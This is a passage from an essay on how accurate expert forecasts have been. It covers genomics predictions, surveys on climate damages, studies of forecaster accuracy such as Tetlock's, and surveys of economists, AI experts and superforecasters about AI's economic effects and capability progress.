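| Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine | 2010 | Met according to Collins, but in 2021 many doctors were still uncomfortable interpreting results |
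| A US ban on genetic discrimination | 2010 | Met in 2008 for health insurance and employment |
| Gene therapy succeeds for a few conditions | 2010 | Late: US approvals for inherited diseases came in 2017 and 2019 |
| Genetic prediction of drug response is standard for many drugs | 2020 | Missed: testing before prescription was still relatively rare in 2021 |
| Every tumour gets a molecular fingerprint that guides treatment | 2020 | Partly met: oncologists routinely use many such markers |
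| A genome costs less than $1,000 | 2030 | Early: Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, claimed it in 2014, and NHGRI's figure first fell below it in 2019 |

GEN concludes that the forecasts have been fairly accurate overall, but several of its experts ran companies that sold genetic technology, which is a reason for caution. Joyner and Paneth (2019) conclude the opposite in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*. They judge Collins by his broadest claims, and their *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* quotes his suggestion in 2000 that "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" would come in perhaps 15 or 20 years. By 2020 cancer treatment had changed a great deal, but most other treatment had not, so the critics have the better case on this claim.

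The predicted date has also moved. In 2010 Collins told HealthDay (*Human genome turns 10*) that most of the revolution lay in the next 10 to 20 years. Reuters' *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting* (2010) reports his view that many early predictions had been "prematurely hyped". Eric Green, who later ran NHGRI, told GEN that bold predictions are useful as inspiration and as a roadmap. If Collins made his predictions partly for those purposes, while leading a project that depended on public money, they may not show what he thought most likely.

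GEN notes that the forecasts did not mention gene editing, which has since produced some of the most striking treatments. In November 2023 British regulators approved the first medicine based on the editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease. Scientists had known since the 1950s that a single change in the protein haemoglobin causes the disease, more than sixty years before anyone could treat it by gene editing. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby who had a rare metabolic disorder, using an editing drug that researchers had designed for his mutation in about six months. For diseases with a single genetic cause, the time between understanding the mechanism and having a treatment may be getting much shorter.

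Genetic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many variants, are the closest equivalent to John's tests. In the British BARCODE1 trial, published in 2025, doctors offered scans and biopsies to men whose scores put them in the top tenth for prostate cancer risk. They found cancer in 40 percent of the men who accepted. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether such screening saves lives. Most doctors do not yet use these scores.

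### What economists contributed

Few economists seem to have published forecasts about genomics with specific dates. In the life sciences, economists have mostly studied past effects, as in the studies cited in a chapter by Cockburn that link new medicines to lower mortality.

The best-known economic figure is also an estimate of past effects. In 2011 Battelle, a research organisation, calculated that the Human Genome Project and the industry around it had generated $796 billion in economic output by 2010, or $141 for every dollar of federal spending after inflation. A foundation set up by Life Technologies, a maker of sequencing machines, paid for the study. The $141 is not a return on investment in the usual sense. Economists often criticise this kind of calculation because it credits a project with activity that might have happened without it. It also counts wages as a gain, although the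 same people could have done other useful work.

Cost-share reasoning would have implied a modest effect on output. Carlson (2013) estimated that American biotechnology revenue exceeded 2 percent of GDP in 2010, though the figure depends on what counts as biotechnology. If productivity in the whole sector rose by 10 percent, output would rise by about 0.2 percent. This estimate leaves out the value of longer and healthier lives, which were most of what the biologists had promised.

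Biologists also made economic calculations. Shendure's review spread the price of a $1,000 genome over a 76-year life and concluded that the genome would pay for itself if it brought $13 of benefit a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the required benefit would be about $51 a year. Neither figure includes the cost of the doctor's time or further tests.

### One fast step among several slow ones

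Collins explained the slow arrival of benefits with what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate the short-term effects of new technologies and underestimate the long-term ones. This law doesn't explain why he predicted that the $1,000 genome would arrive about fifteen years later than it did.

A better explanation is that cheap sequencing speeds up only one of the steps between a disease and its treatment. Collins put the cost of finding the cystic fibrosis gene at $50 million, and by 2010 he thought a good graduate student could do it in a few days. But even if Collins had found the gene in a day, the drugs of 2019 would still have taken decades to develop. The economists' reasoning about cost shares also applies to time. If finding a gene takes five years out of thirty-five, making that step instant shortens the wait by a seventh.

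In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. This finding supports reasoning from mechanism to benefit when choosing which drugs to develop, but it helps little in forecasting when treatments will arrive.

Some biologists and doctors considered the steps separately. In the discussion the National Research Council published in 2006, the geneticist Huntington Willard said that if he had a $1,000 genome the next day, he would spend a decade on research before bringing it into patient care. The cardiologist Eric Topol thought its value to research was obvious but its value in the clinic was a separate question. Willard, Topol, Davis and Waterston correctly expected either cheap sequencing soon or better medicine only much later.

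## Whether a forecaster's field predicts the forecast or its accuracy

Szilard and Fermi had similar training but disagreed about the chain reaction. The engineers and physicists who predicted when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb differed in what they knew and wanted as well as in their training. Individual cases like these can't separate the effect of a forecaster's field from the effects of everything else about the person. Researchers have learned more by asking groups of experts the same questions and by scoring large collections of old predictions.

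These studies examine whether people from different fields make different forecasts and whether people in some fields are right more often. Training could shape what people expect without making them more accurate.

### The same question for scientists and economists

The largest known gap between fields comes from a survey about climate change. For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus interviewed ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers. He called both the range of their answers and the difference between mainstream economists and natural scientists enormous.

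Nordhaus gave all the experts the same three scenarios: warming of 3°C by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. For each, they estimated how much smaller world output would be than without warming.

Climate change is not a technology, but Nordhaus's survey avoids the usual problem of different professions answering different questions. He specified the physical change in advance, so both fields forecast the effects of the same warming. Two of his scenarios reach 6°C of warming at different speeds, which shows how much harm the experts expected from the speed itself. When the warming came 85 years sooner, their mean estimate of the loss rose from 6.1 to 10.4 percent. The median rose only from 4.7 to 5.5 percent, so a few people account for most of the increase in the mean.

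Roughgarden and Schneider's *Climate Change Policy* (1999) reprints the individual answers and the averages for each group. The table shows the average best guess of the percentage of world output lost.

| Group | 3°C by 2090 | 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0 | 38.5 |
| Environmental economists | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5 | 3.9 |
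| All who answered | 3.6 | 10.4 |

The natural scientists expected about nine times as much damage from 3°C of warming as the mostly mainstream economists did, and about ten times as much from 6°C. When Roughgarden and Schneider put the natural scientists' estimates into Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, the optimal carbon tax came out about six times as high.

Critics often quote a larger gap. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, say the scientists expected 30 times as much damage as economists from outside environmental economics. An earlier article by Steve Keen, which Willer (2023) submitted as testimony to the Oregon legislature, gives the two groups' average estimates of lost output as 12.3 and 0.4 percent. The 0.4 percent figure can't be right, because there were eight such economists and even the eight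 lowest answers in the survey average 0.8 percent. Nordhaus also asked how likely the world was to lose a quarter or more of its output, and the passage Keen and colleagues quote is about a "calamitous outcome". The thirtyfold gap is therefore probably in the odds of a catastrophe, and the gap in expected damage is about ninefold.

Even the ninefold gap is based on very few people's answers. The natural scientists' averages match the answers of two respondents, who expected losses of 5 and 21 percent from 3°C. The first was closer to the typical economist than to the other scientist. A third natural scientist, who had spent a career studying the atmosphere, refused to give numbers and wrote, "I marvel that economists are willing to make quantitative estimates". The environmental economists' average depends heavily on one person who expected a loss of 16.3 percent. This economist was one of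 the three most worried respondents, contrary to Keen and colleagues' deduction that all three were climate scientists.

The comments Nordhaus collected suggest that economists and natural scientists started from different assumptions. One economist thought that only energy and brain power limited growth in the long run, and that people with enough of both could adapt to almost anything. Another respondent joked that economists know as little about ecosystems as natural scientists do about how adaptable societies are.

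The groups disagreed less about how damage grows with temperature. Doubling the warming roughly tripled the natural scientists' estimate and multiplied the mainstream group's by 2.6, so they differed mainly over how much damage the first few degrees would do.

Part of the gap may also reflect disagreement about what counts as a loss rather than about what will happen. Roughgarden and Schneider found that people who expected large losses tended to place more of them outside the national accounts, which omit harm to wildlife, for example. One economist gave no weight to the mere existence of species: "I don't care about ants except for drugs."

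### Were the economists wrong?

Keen and colleagues argue that the low estimates come from bad methods, which they trace to a 1991 paper in which Nordhaus sorted American industries by their sensitivity to climate. About 3 percent of output came from highly sensitive industries such as farming, 10 percent from moderately sensitive ones, and 87 percent from industries that he thought warming would hardly affect. He estimated that 3°C of warming would cost the United States about a quarter of one percent of its income. He then raised the figure to 1 percent to cover what he had left out, an adjustment he called "purely ad hoc".

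This is a form of cost-share reasoning, and Keen and colleagues identify a weakness in it. Factories and offices operate indoors, but they depend on electricity, raw materials and workers who can survive the heat outside. An industry's present share of income doesn't measure how much damage would follow if its output became scarce and nothing could replace it.

Their other main criticism is that Nordhaus's model has no tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, shifts into a different state. The model relates damage to the square of the temperature rise, which gives a smooth curve. Nordhaus cited a 2008 survey of climate scientists, led by Timothy Lenton, as consistent with this choice. But Lenton's team found that several tipping points could come within the century, and warned that smooth projections could give society a false sense of security.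 Lenton is one of the critics, so he is hardly neutral, but he is well placed to say what his own survey concluded.

Keen and colleagues also object that most of Nordhaus's respondents were not experts on climate damage, and that averaging their answers hid their disagreement. Nordhaus reported the disagreement, but later users of the survey often left it out. The UN climate panel's 2014 report used only the overall average for 3°C of warming, a loss of 3.6 percent, although no respondent's best guess was between 3 and 5 percent.

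Keen's own figures are no more reliable. He notes in an earlier article that fossil fuels supply about 85 percent of the world's energy and that energy use and output have risen almost exactly together. He concludes that if people had decided in 2020 to stop adding carbon dioxide to the air, world output would have fallen by something like 85 percent. This assumes that industries could find no substitute for the lost fuel, whereas Nordhaus assumed that most industries could carry on much as before. Keen is also an economist, so the dispute is not simply between professions. Nobody can yet score either side's forecasts, because Nordhaus's nearest scenario ends in 2090.

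### A smaller gap among people who study the subject

Economists gave more worrying answers in later surveys. Skeptical Science's *95% consensus of expert economists* describes a 2015 survey of 365 economists who had published on climate change. On average they expected a loss of about 10 percent of GDP by the end of the century, which is closer to the estimates of Nordhaus's natural scientists than to those of his mainstream economists. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) surveyed 738 economists, who widely agreed that the benefits of cutting net emissions to zero by mid-century would probably justify the costs. Only 34 percent of those invited took part, and people worried about the climate may have been more willing to answer.

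Neither survey included natural scientists, but a larger one did. Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, asked economists and climate scientists for the most likely loss of GDP by 2066 if governments took no further action. The 113 economists expected 8.6 percent on average and the 220 climate scientists 12.1 percent. The averages for 2150 were closer, at 29.0 and 31.5 percent. Individual answers for 2066 ranged from 2 to 30 percent, so a person's field would have been very little help in guessing their forecast.

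Pindyck also converted the answers into the damage done by each ton of carbon dioxide. The average was $174 for economists and $316 for climate scientists. But when he pooled each group's answers before making the calculation, which field's figure was higher depended on the probability curve he fitted. One curve gave $149 for economists and $200 for climate scientists, while another gave $348 for economists and $270 for climate scientists.

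Pindyck may have found a much smaller gap than Nordhaus because he chose people who had done research on climate change, whereas eight of Nordhaus's ten economists worked mainly on other subjects. More than twenty years of further evidence may also have brought the fields closer together. Pindyck's questions, unlike Nordhaus's, did not fix the amount of warming, and he removed the most extreme answers before calculating these averages. If the choice of people was the main reason, training most affects the forecasts of those who know little about the particular case and have to rely on their field's usual assumptions.

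### Where energy experts work

Experts can also differ in how sure they are. In *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016) combined 19 elicitations in which 215 experts from universities, companies and government estimated what five energy technologies would cost in 2030. Nemet and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each forecast by dividing the gap between the expert's high and low estimates (the 90th and 10th percentiles) by the middle estimate.

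Academics gave ranges about 12 percent wider than those of company experts. If a company expert gave a middle cost estimate of $100 and a range $80 wide, a typical academic with the same middle estimate would have given a range about $90 wide. Government experts also gave wider ranges than company experts, but the difference was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis.

Other influences on the width of experts' ranges were at least as strong, and the survey method and the technology mattered more than where the experts worked. European experts gave ranges about 12 percent narrower than Americans did. Experts interviewed in person gave ranges 33 percent wider than those who answered online or by post, perhaps because an interviewer can prompt them to consider more possibilities. Forecasts for carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from a power plant's exhaust, had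 ranges 63 percent wider than those for solar power.

Wider ranges may well be better, since Meng and colleagues found that energy experts' ranges had too often missed the actual cost. But the experts in this study were forecasting costs in 2030, so nobody can check their forecasts yet. An expert's employer is also a poor indicator of their training, because an engineer can work for a university, a company or a ministry.

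*Comparing future patterns of energy system change in 2°C scenarios*, by van Sluisveld, Harmsen and colleagues, compared the forecasts of 39 specialists in wind, solar, nuclear, biomass and carbon capture with those of seven computer models of the kind governments use to plan energy policy. These models represent the economy, the energy system and the climate together, and look for the cheapest way to meet a target. The models and the specialists broadly agreed on the direction of change if governments adopted no climate policy. If governments limited warming to 2°C, the models relied more on nuclear power and carbon capture, while the specialists expected more growth in renewable energy, especially solar.

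Enthusiasm for one's own technology doesn't easily explain this, because the specialists included six in nuclear power and seven in carbon capture. Developments since the 2014–2016 interviews have been more in line with the specialists' forecasts. Solar power's share of the world's electricity rose from about 1 percent in 2015 to about 7 percent in 2024, while nuclear output barely grew and carbon capture remained rare at power plants. This is a weak test, since governments have not followed the policy either forecast assumed. Like the study by Meng and colleagues, it also compares people with models rather than one profession with another.

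### Who has been right more often

Groups of forecasters disagree, including about AI, and finding out which group to believe requires forecasts whose outcomes are known. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular technology was unrelated to it. Wise concluded that one expert, or non-expert, was about as good a predictor as another.

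Wise's result is the most direct evidence on accuracy because it concerns technology and covers decades of change. But Wise counted predictions that were still "in the process" of coming true, which is generous and doesn't test whether forecasters got the date right. Experts may also have attempted harder predictions. If an electrical engineer predicted a particular kind of motor while a journalist predicted that electricity would become more common, equal scores would hide a difference in knowledge.

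Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than they predicted technical changes. This makes raw comparisons between professions unfair. Suppose engineers and economists both get 50 percent of their predictions about technical changes right, but only 30 percent of their predictions about effects. If 80 percent of the engineers' predictions are about technical changes and 80 percent of the economists' are about effects, the engineers will score 46 percent overall and the economists 34 percent.

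He also found that predictions that things would stay the same did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change. A general modelling prior favouring either would therefore not have helped much in those fifty years.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a much larger test, which he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about twenty years, starting in the 1980s, he collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. They typically forecast whether a measure such as a country's economic growth or military spending would rise, fall or stay about the same.

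Economists, political scientists, historians and journalists were about equally accurate. A doctorate, long experience or access to secret information made little difference. Experts did no better in their own specialities than on subjects they knew only from general reading. Simple rules that extended recent trends were more accurate than most of the experts.

The experts' style of thought made more difference. Tetlock borrowed the old labels "hedgehogs" for experts who explained most events with a single theory and trusted it, and "foxes" for those who combined several ideas, looked for exceptions and changed their minds more readily. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own fields, where they knew enough to build a convincing case for almost anything.

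Overconfident forecasts score badly under the usual rule, which takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For events that happen 60 percent of the time, a forecaster who always says 60 percent has an average error of 0.24. One who always says 90 percent has an average error of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by always saying 50 percent.

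Each profession has both foxes and hedgehogs. An economist who applies cost shares to every invention and a physicist who thinks only about energy per kilogram resemble each other more than they resemble colleagues who use both methods. Tetlock's finding fits Vanston's advice to look at a problem from at least two perspectives. But Tetlock did not assign people a style of thought at random, so he can't show that teaching hedgehogs to think like foxes would make them more accurate.

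The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested academics on a narrower task in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). They paid thousands of people online to alternately press two keys for ten minutes and varied the pay or encouragement. They then showed 208 academic experts, mostly economists and psychologists, the results for three levels of pay and asked them to predict how hard people had worked under 15 other conditions.

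The experts' field did not predict their accuracy, and neither did their rank, number of citations or experience with this kind of experiment. Experts made smaller errors than non-experts on average, but they were no better at ranking the conditions from least to most effective. Averaging forecasts helped far more than choosing a particular kind of expert, since the average of all the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts.

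### Too few breaks to tell

These studies may provide little evidence about technological discontinuities, because they contain so few. Most of Tetlock's questions concerned ordinary political and economic changes. DellaVigna and Pope's experts had already seen three results, and the others mostly fell within a similar range. The period Wise studied included the aeroplane and radio but ended just before the atomic bomb and the electronic computer.

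An advantage in forecasting rare events is easy to miss in an overall score, even if those events matter more than all the others combined. Suppose 3 of every 100 questions concern real breaks, and physicists get all of these right while economists get them all wrong. If both groups are right about half the time on the other questions, physicists will score about 51.5 percent and economists 48.5 percent. A researcher would need more than 4,000 independent forecasts from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

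A simple count also gives every forecast the same weight. For Szilard, it would include his failures with beryllium and indium but give no extra weight to his prediction of the chain reaction. Tetlock acknowledged a similar problem with hedgehogs, who sometimes foresaw dramatic changes that others missed but also predicted many that never came.

The objection is strongest in fields whose theories set firm limits. Physics constrains the energy in a kilogram of uranium more tightly than any branch of political science constrains the outcome of an election, so a study of elections or key-pressing can't rule out an advantage for physicists on questions about energy.

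But the history of nuclear energy gives little reason to assume such an advantage is large. Millikan, Szilard and Bohr all knew the physics and still disagreed about what people could do with it.

Testing the objection properly would require many forecasts by people from several fields, all about breaks, including breaks that never came.

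## What economists, AI researchers and practised forecasters expect of AI

Researchers have begun asking people from several fields the same questions about AI. The most detailed survey so far is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts of the American economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, whatever their training.

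Many forecasts of AI's effects also contain a hidden forecast of its abilities. Karger and colleagues separated the two by asking for the odds of three scenarios, which describe what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant, and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
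- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can finish years of research in months or days.

An ability counted only if AI could match people's current cost and reliability. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent, and the public gave it 18 percent.

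Respondents then forecast the economy, first without assuming any particular scenario and then assuming each one in turn. The table shows their median forecasts of annual growth in real GDP. The last column shows the forecast percentage of adults working or looking for work in 2050. The actual figure in early 2025 was 62.6%.

| Group | Growth 2025–29, overall | Growth 2025–29, rapid AI | Growth 2045–49, overall | Growth 2045–49, rapid AI | In the labour force in 2050, rapid AI |
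|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 55.0 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 54.0 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 54.6 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 57.7 |

All four groups expected economic growth by 2030 to be little changed from the 2.4 percent a year of the previous five years. Most official and private forecasts were lower, at around 2 percent. The groups differed most about the 2040s under rapid AI progress. The economists forecast annual growth of 3.5 percent, which would double the economy in 20 years, while the AI experts forecast 5.3 percent, which would double it in 13 or 14.

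The AI experts were more optimistic about growth than about how its gains would be shared. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected the median household to earn $95,000 in 2050, compared with the economists' $100,000. They also expected workers to receive 40 percent of output, while the economists expected 45 percent.

### Strong AI and ordinary growth

Economists gave 61 percent odds to moderate or rapid AI progress and still expected ordinary growth. Their median forecasts for 2025 to 2029 were 2.0 percent growth with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate and 3.3 percent with rapid. Weighting these by the average odds gives 2.5 percent, which is consistent with their expectation of ordinary growth. They thought that AI able to outdo people at most tasks would add only 1.3 percentage points to growth, compared with AI that is merely a good assistant.

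In their written explanations, economists most often said that people adopt new technologies slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, much as Paul David had used electric motors to explain why computers were slow to have an effect. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some cited an ageing population, trade wars and climate change, which resemble Robert Gordon's headwinds.

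Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little effect on growth by 2030, but it is a weaker reason to expect only 3.5 percent growth in the late 2040s, when AI of this kind would have existed for at least 15 years. To justify that forecast by slow adoption, a forecaster would have to assume a delay about as long as electricity's.

The economists also seemed to share Herbert Simon's view that people would keep their jobs even if machines could do everything. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI can surpass every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker, they expected business and analytical jobs to make up about 20 percent of the labour force in 2050, the same share as now. Superforecasters expected 16 percent.

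Economists were much less sure of their forecasts under rapid AI progress. They typically gave a 10 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would be above 7 percent. Their pooled forecasts give about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the labour force in 2050. Karger and colleagues roughly estimate that, at the median forecast of 55 percent, AI would have removed about ten million people from the labour force.

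### Disagreement about abilities or effects

Forecasts varied more within groups than between them. Under rapid progress, the four groups' median forecasts for growth to 2030 ranged from 3.3 to 3.7 percent, while the middle half of the economists' forecasts alone ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. Profession mattered more in forecasts for the late 2040s, where economists and AI experts differed by 1.8 points, a gap half the size of the economists' forecast.

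The source of economists' disagreement is harder to establish. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collected 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Cunningham, an economist, concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, forecasters would largely agree on the effects if they agreed on how capable AI would become.

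Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean) into its sources. For growth to 2030, about 84 percent of the variance came from economists' uncertainty about their own answers. The other 16 percent came from disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. Disagreement about how likely each scenario was accounted for only 0.3 percent of the total.

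That last figure is small partly because these economists expected even strong AI to have modest effects. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 5 percent chance and another gives it 35 percent. If rapid progress raises growth from 2.4 to 3.4 percent, their overall forecasts differ by 0.3 points. If it raised growth to 30 percent, their forecasts would differ by more than eight points. Cunningham's collection includes models with growth of 18 and 30 percent, so Karger's team and Cunningham could both be right about the forecasts they examined.

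The calculation also has two technical weaknesses. It merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which is more likely as disagreement about AI's effects. This can't matter much, since an economist who gave the slow scenario a 17 percent chance and one who gave it 60 percent would differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point in their growth forecasts. The more serious weakness is that the rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may have pictured AI slightly better than people and another AI far beyond them. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because most people who departed from the scenarios did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics.

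In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil lists the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption together as one of two core disagreements about the future of work. The camps Tawil describes mix professions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among those who expect slow change, while the economist Anton Korinek is in the alarmed camp with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

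### Who answered the survey

Karger and colleagues invited nearly 4,900 economists and AI experts, and about 3 percent finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who finished were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Only two came from the list of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. Adjusting the results for experience and region made little difference, but could not correct for how interested people were in AI.

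The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards them. It may also have missed the people who expect the most from AI. The typical AI expert in the survey thought growth would be 5.3 percent in the late 2040s even with rapid progress. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes Amodei as saying that AI could raise growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as saying it could reach 30 percent or more. Aschenbrenner studied economics at university, so people trained in economics do not always make moderate forecasts.

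### One formula, very different answers

The lowest estimate in Cunningham's collection is by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. Acemoglu applied cost-share reasoning to AI in four steps:

1. AI could affect about 20 percent of the tasks that American workers do.
2. Firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which is 4.6 percent of all tasks.
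3. Automation will save 27 percent of the labour cost of each.
4. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, about 57 percent on these figures, so the total saving is 0.71 percent.

Acemoglu's estimate adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. He lowered the ten-year total to 0.53 percent because some tasks depend heavily on context, which makes them harder for AI to learn.

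Other economists used similar arithmetic and got far larger results. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula to their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his estimate. In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed that AI would make knowledge workers 30 percent more productive. Knowledge work makes up about 60 percent of the economy, so output would rise by 18 percent over ten years, some 25 times Acemoglu's figure.

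ProMarket attributes such differences to each estimate's model and assumptions. Here the models are nearly the same. Each multiplies a saving by the share of work that AI will change, and most of the difference comes from that share, which ranges from 4.6 to 60 percent. Forecasters can't use cost-share reasoning to choose the share, because it depends on what AI will be able to do and where firms will use it.

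Cunningham (2025) argues that Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel in effect assume AI will not improve, because they extrapolate from what existing systems can do. Acemoglu's starting figure of 20 percent comes from a 2023 study of which tasks language models could help with. Estimates of this kind also tend to leave out new products. The Penn Wharton Budget Model acknowledges this omission in its own estimate of 1.5 percent by 2035. The economists who studied atomic power also assumed a fixed set of uses, but they had good engineering reasons, and nobody has given a similar reason for AI.

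Acemoglu's forecast runs to about 2034 and will be hard to score even then, because 0.07 points a year is much smaller than the usual variation in productivity growth. The 4.6 percent figure is easier to check. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI already assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. This suggests that 4.6 percent is low for a whole decade, though it doesn't refute Acemoglu, because a worker can get help from AI without the firm saving anything.

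### When AI does the research

Models of explosive growth assume instead that AI will eventually do both ordinary work and research. At present, a richer country can't quickly get many more scientists, because raising and training them takes decades. If AI could do their work, a country could get more research by building more computers. The research would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more computers.

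Suppose an economy starts out growing at 3 percent a year and its growth rate rises in proportion to its output. Output doubles in about 17 years, again in about 8 more and a third time in about 4 more, whereas at a constant growth rate every doubling would take the same time. Mathematically, output becomes infinite after about 33 years. No real economy could do that, but growth would keep accelerating until something else, such as energy or regulation, held it back.

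Korinek and Philip Trammell, a co-author of the Karger survey, reviewed models of this kind in 2023 and found that automating both production and research could make growth accelerate in this way. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against, and gave roughly even odds of growth far above past rates by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

Two other models give specific growth rates. In Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model, if AI automates all work within 20 years, growth rises to about 18 percent a year while wages fall by about 85 percent. GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI, gives a growth rate of 30 percent by 2035 under its default settings. Cunningham reports that Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect such growth in the United States that soon. GATE's builders intended it for qualitative insights rather than precise predictions.

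These models combine several assumptions that forecasters used for earlier technologies. They extend the steady growth of computing power, as an engineer would, and derive the economic consequences with economists' equations. They also include diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues found that ideas take ever more research to produce, which would slow the cycle and could stop it from accelerating. Much depends on whether AI can do all of the research. If some step still needs people, or experiments that take years, that step limits the pace of the whole process, as clinical trials did after genome sequencing became cheap.

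Economists built most of these models. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* notes that Acemoglu and Korinek are both leading scholars and published their estimates in the same prestigious working paper series. Acemoglu's estimate is 0.07 percent a year and Korinek's is 18 percent, about 250 times as high, although Korinek's is for a scenario that Acemoglu does not consider.

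### Capability forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease in a 2022 tournament. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known.

Both groups underestimated AI's progress. Across three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Improvements in the same kind of AI system explain all four results, so the four forecasting errors are not independent.

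The experts' more accurate forecasts on AI may reflect optimism about new technology as much as knowledge. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about clean energy, where both groups overestimated progress. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The typical forecaster did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

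Todd, a writer on AI, scored more recent forecasts in October 2026, including several of his own. Some of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |
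| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI can do three-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | April 2026 |
| 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |

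Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

The researchers, who had published at leading AI conferences, made their worst forecast about mathematics, where the date they gave was about 28 years too late. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Simon had made the opposite mistake in 1957, when he predicted that computers would prove an important theorem within ten years. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the recent progress, and the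 cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and he was unsure whether this would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. If a score rises from 2 to 4 percent and keeps doubling, four more steps bring it to 64 percent, whereas adding two points each time brings it only to 12. Both errors concern which trend to extend. A forecaster who assumed smooth growth and extended the newer trend would have done better than one who hedged between the two.

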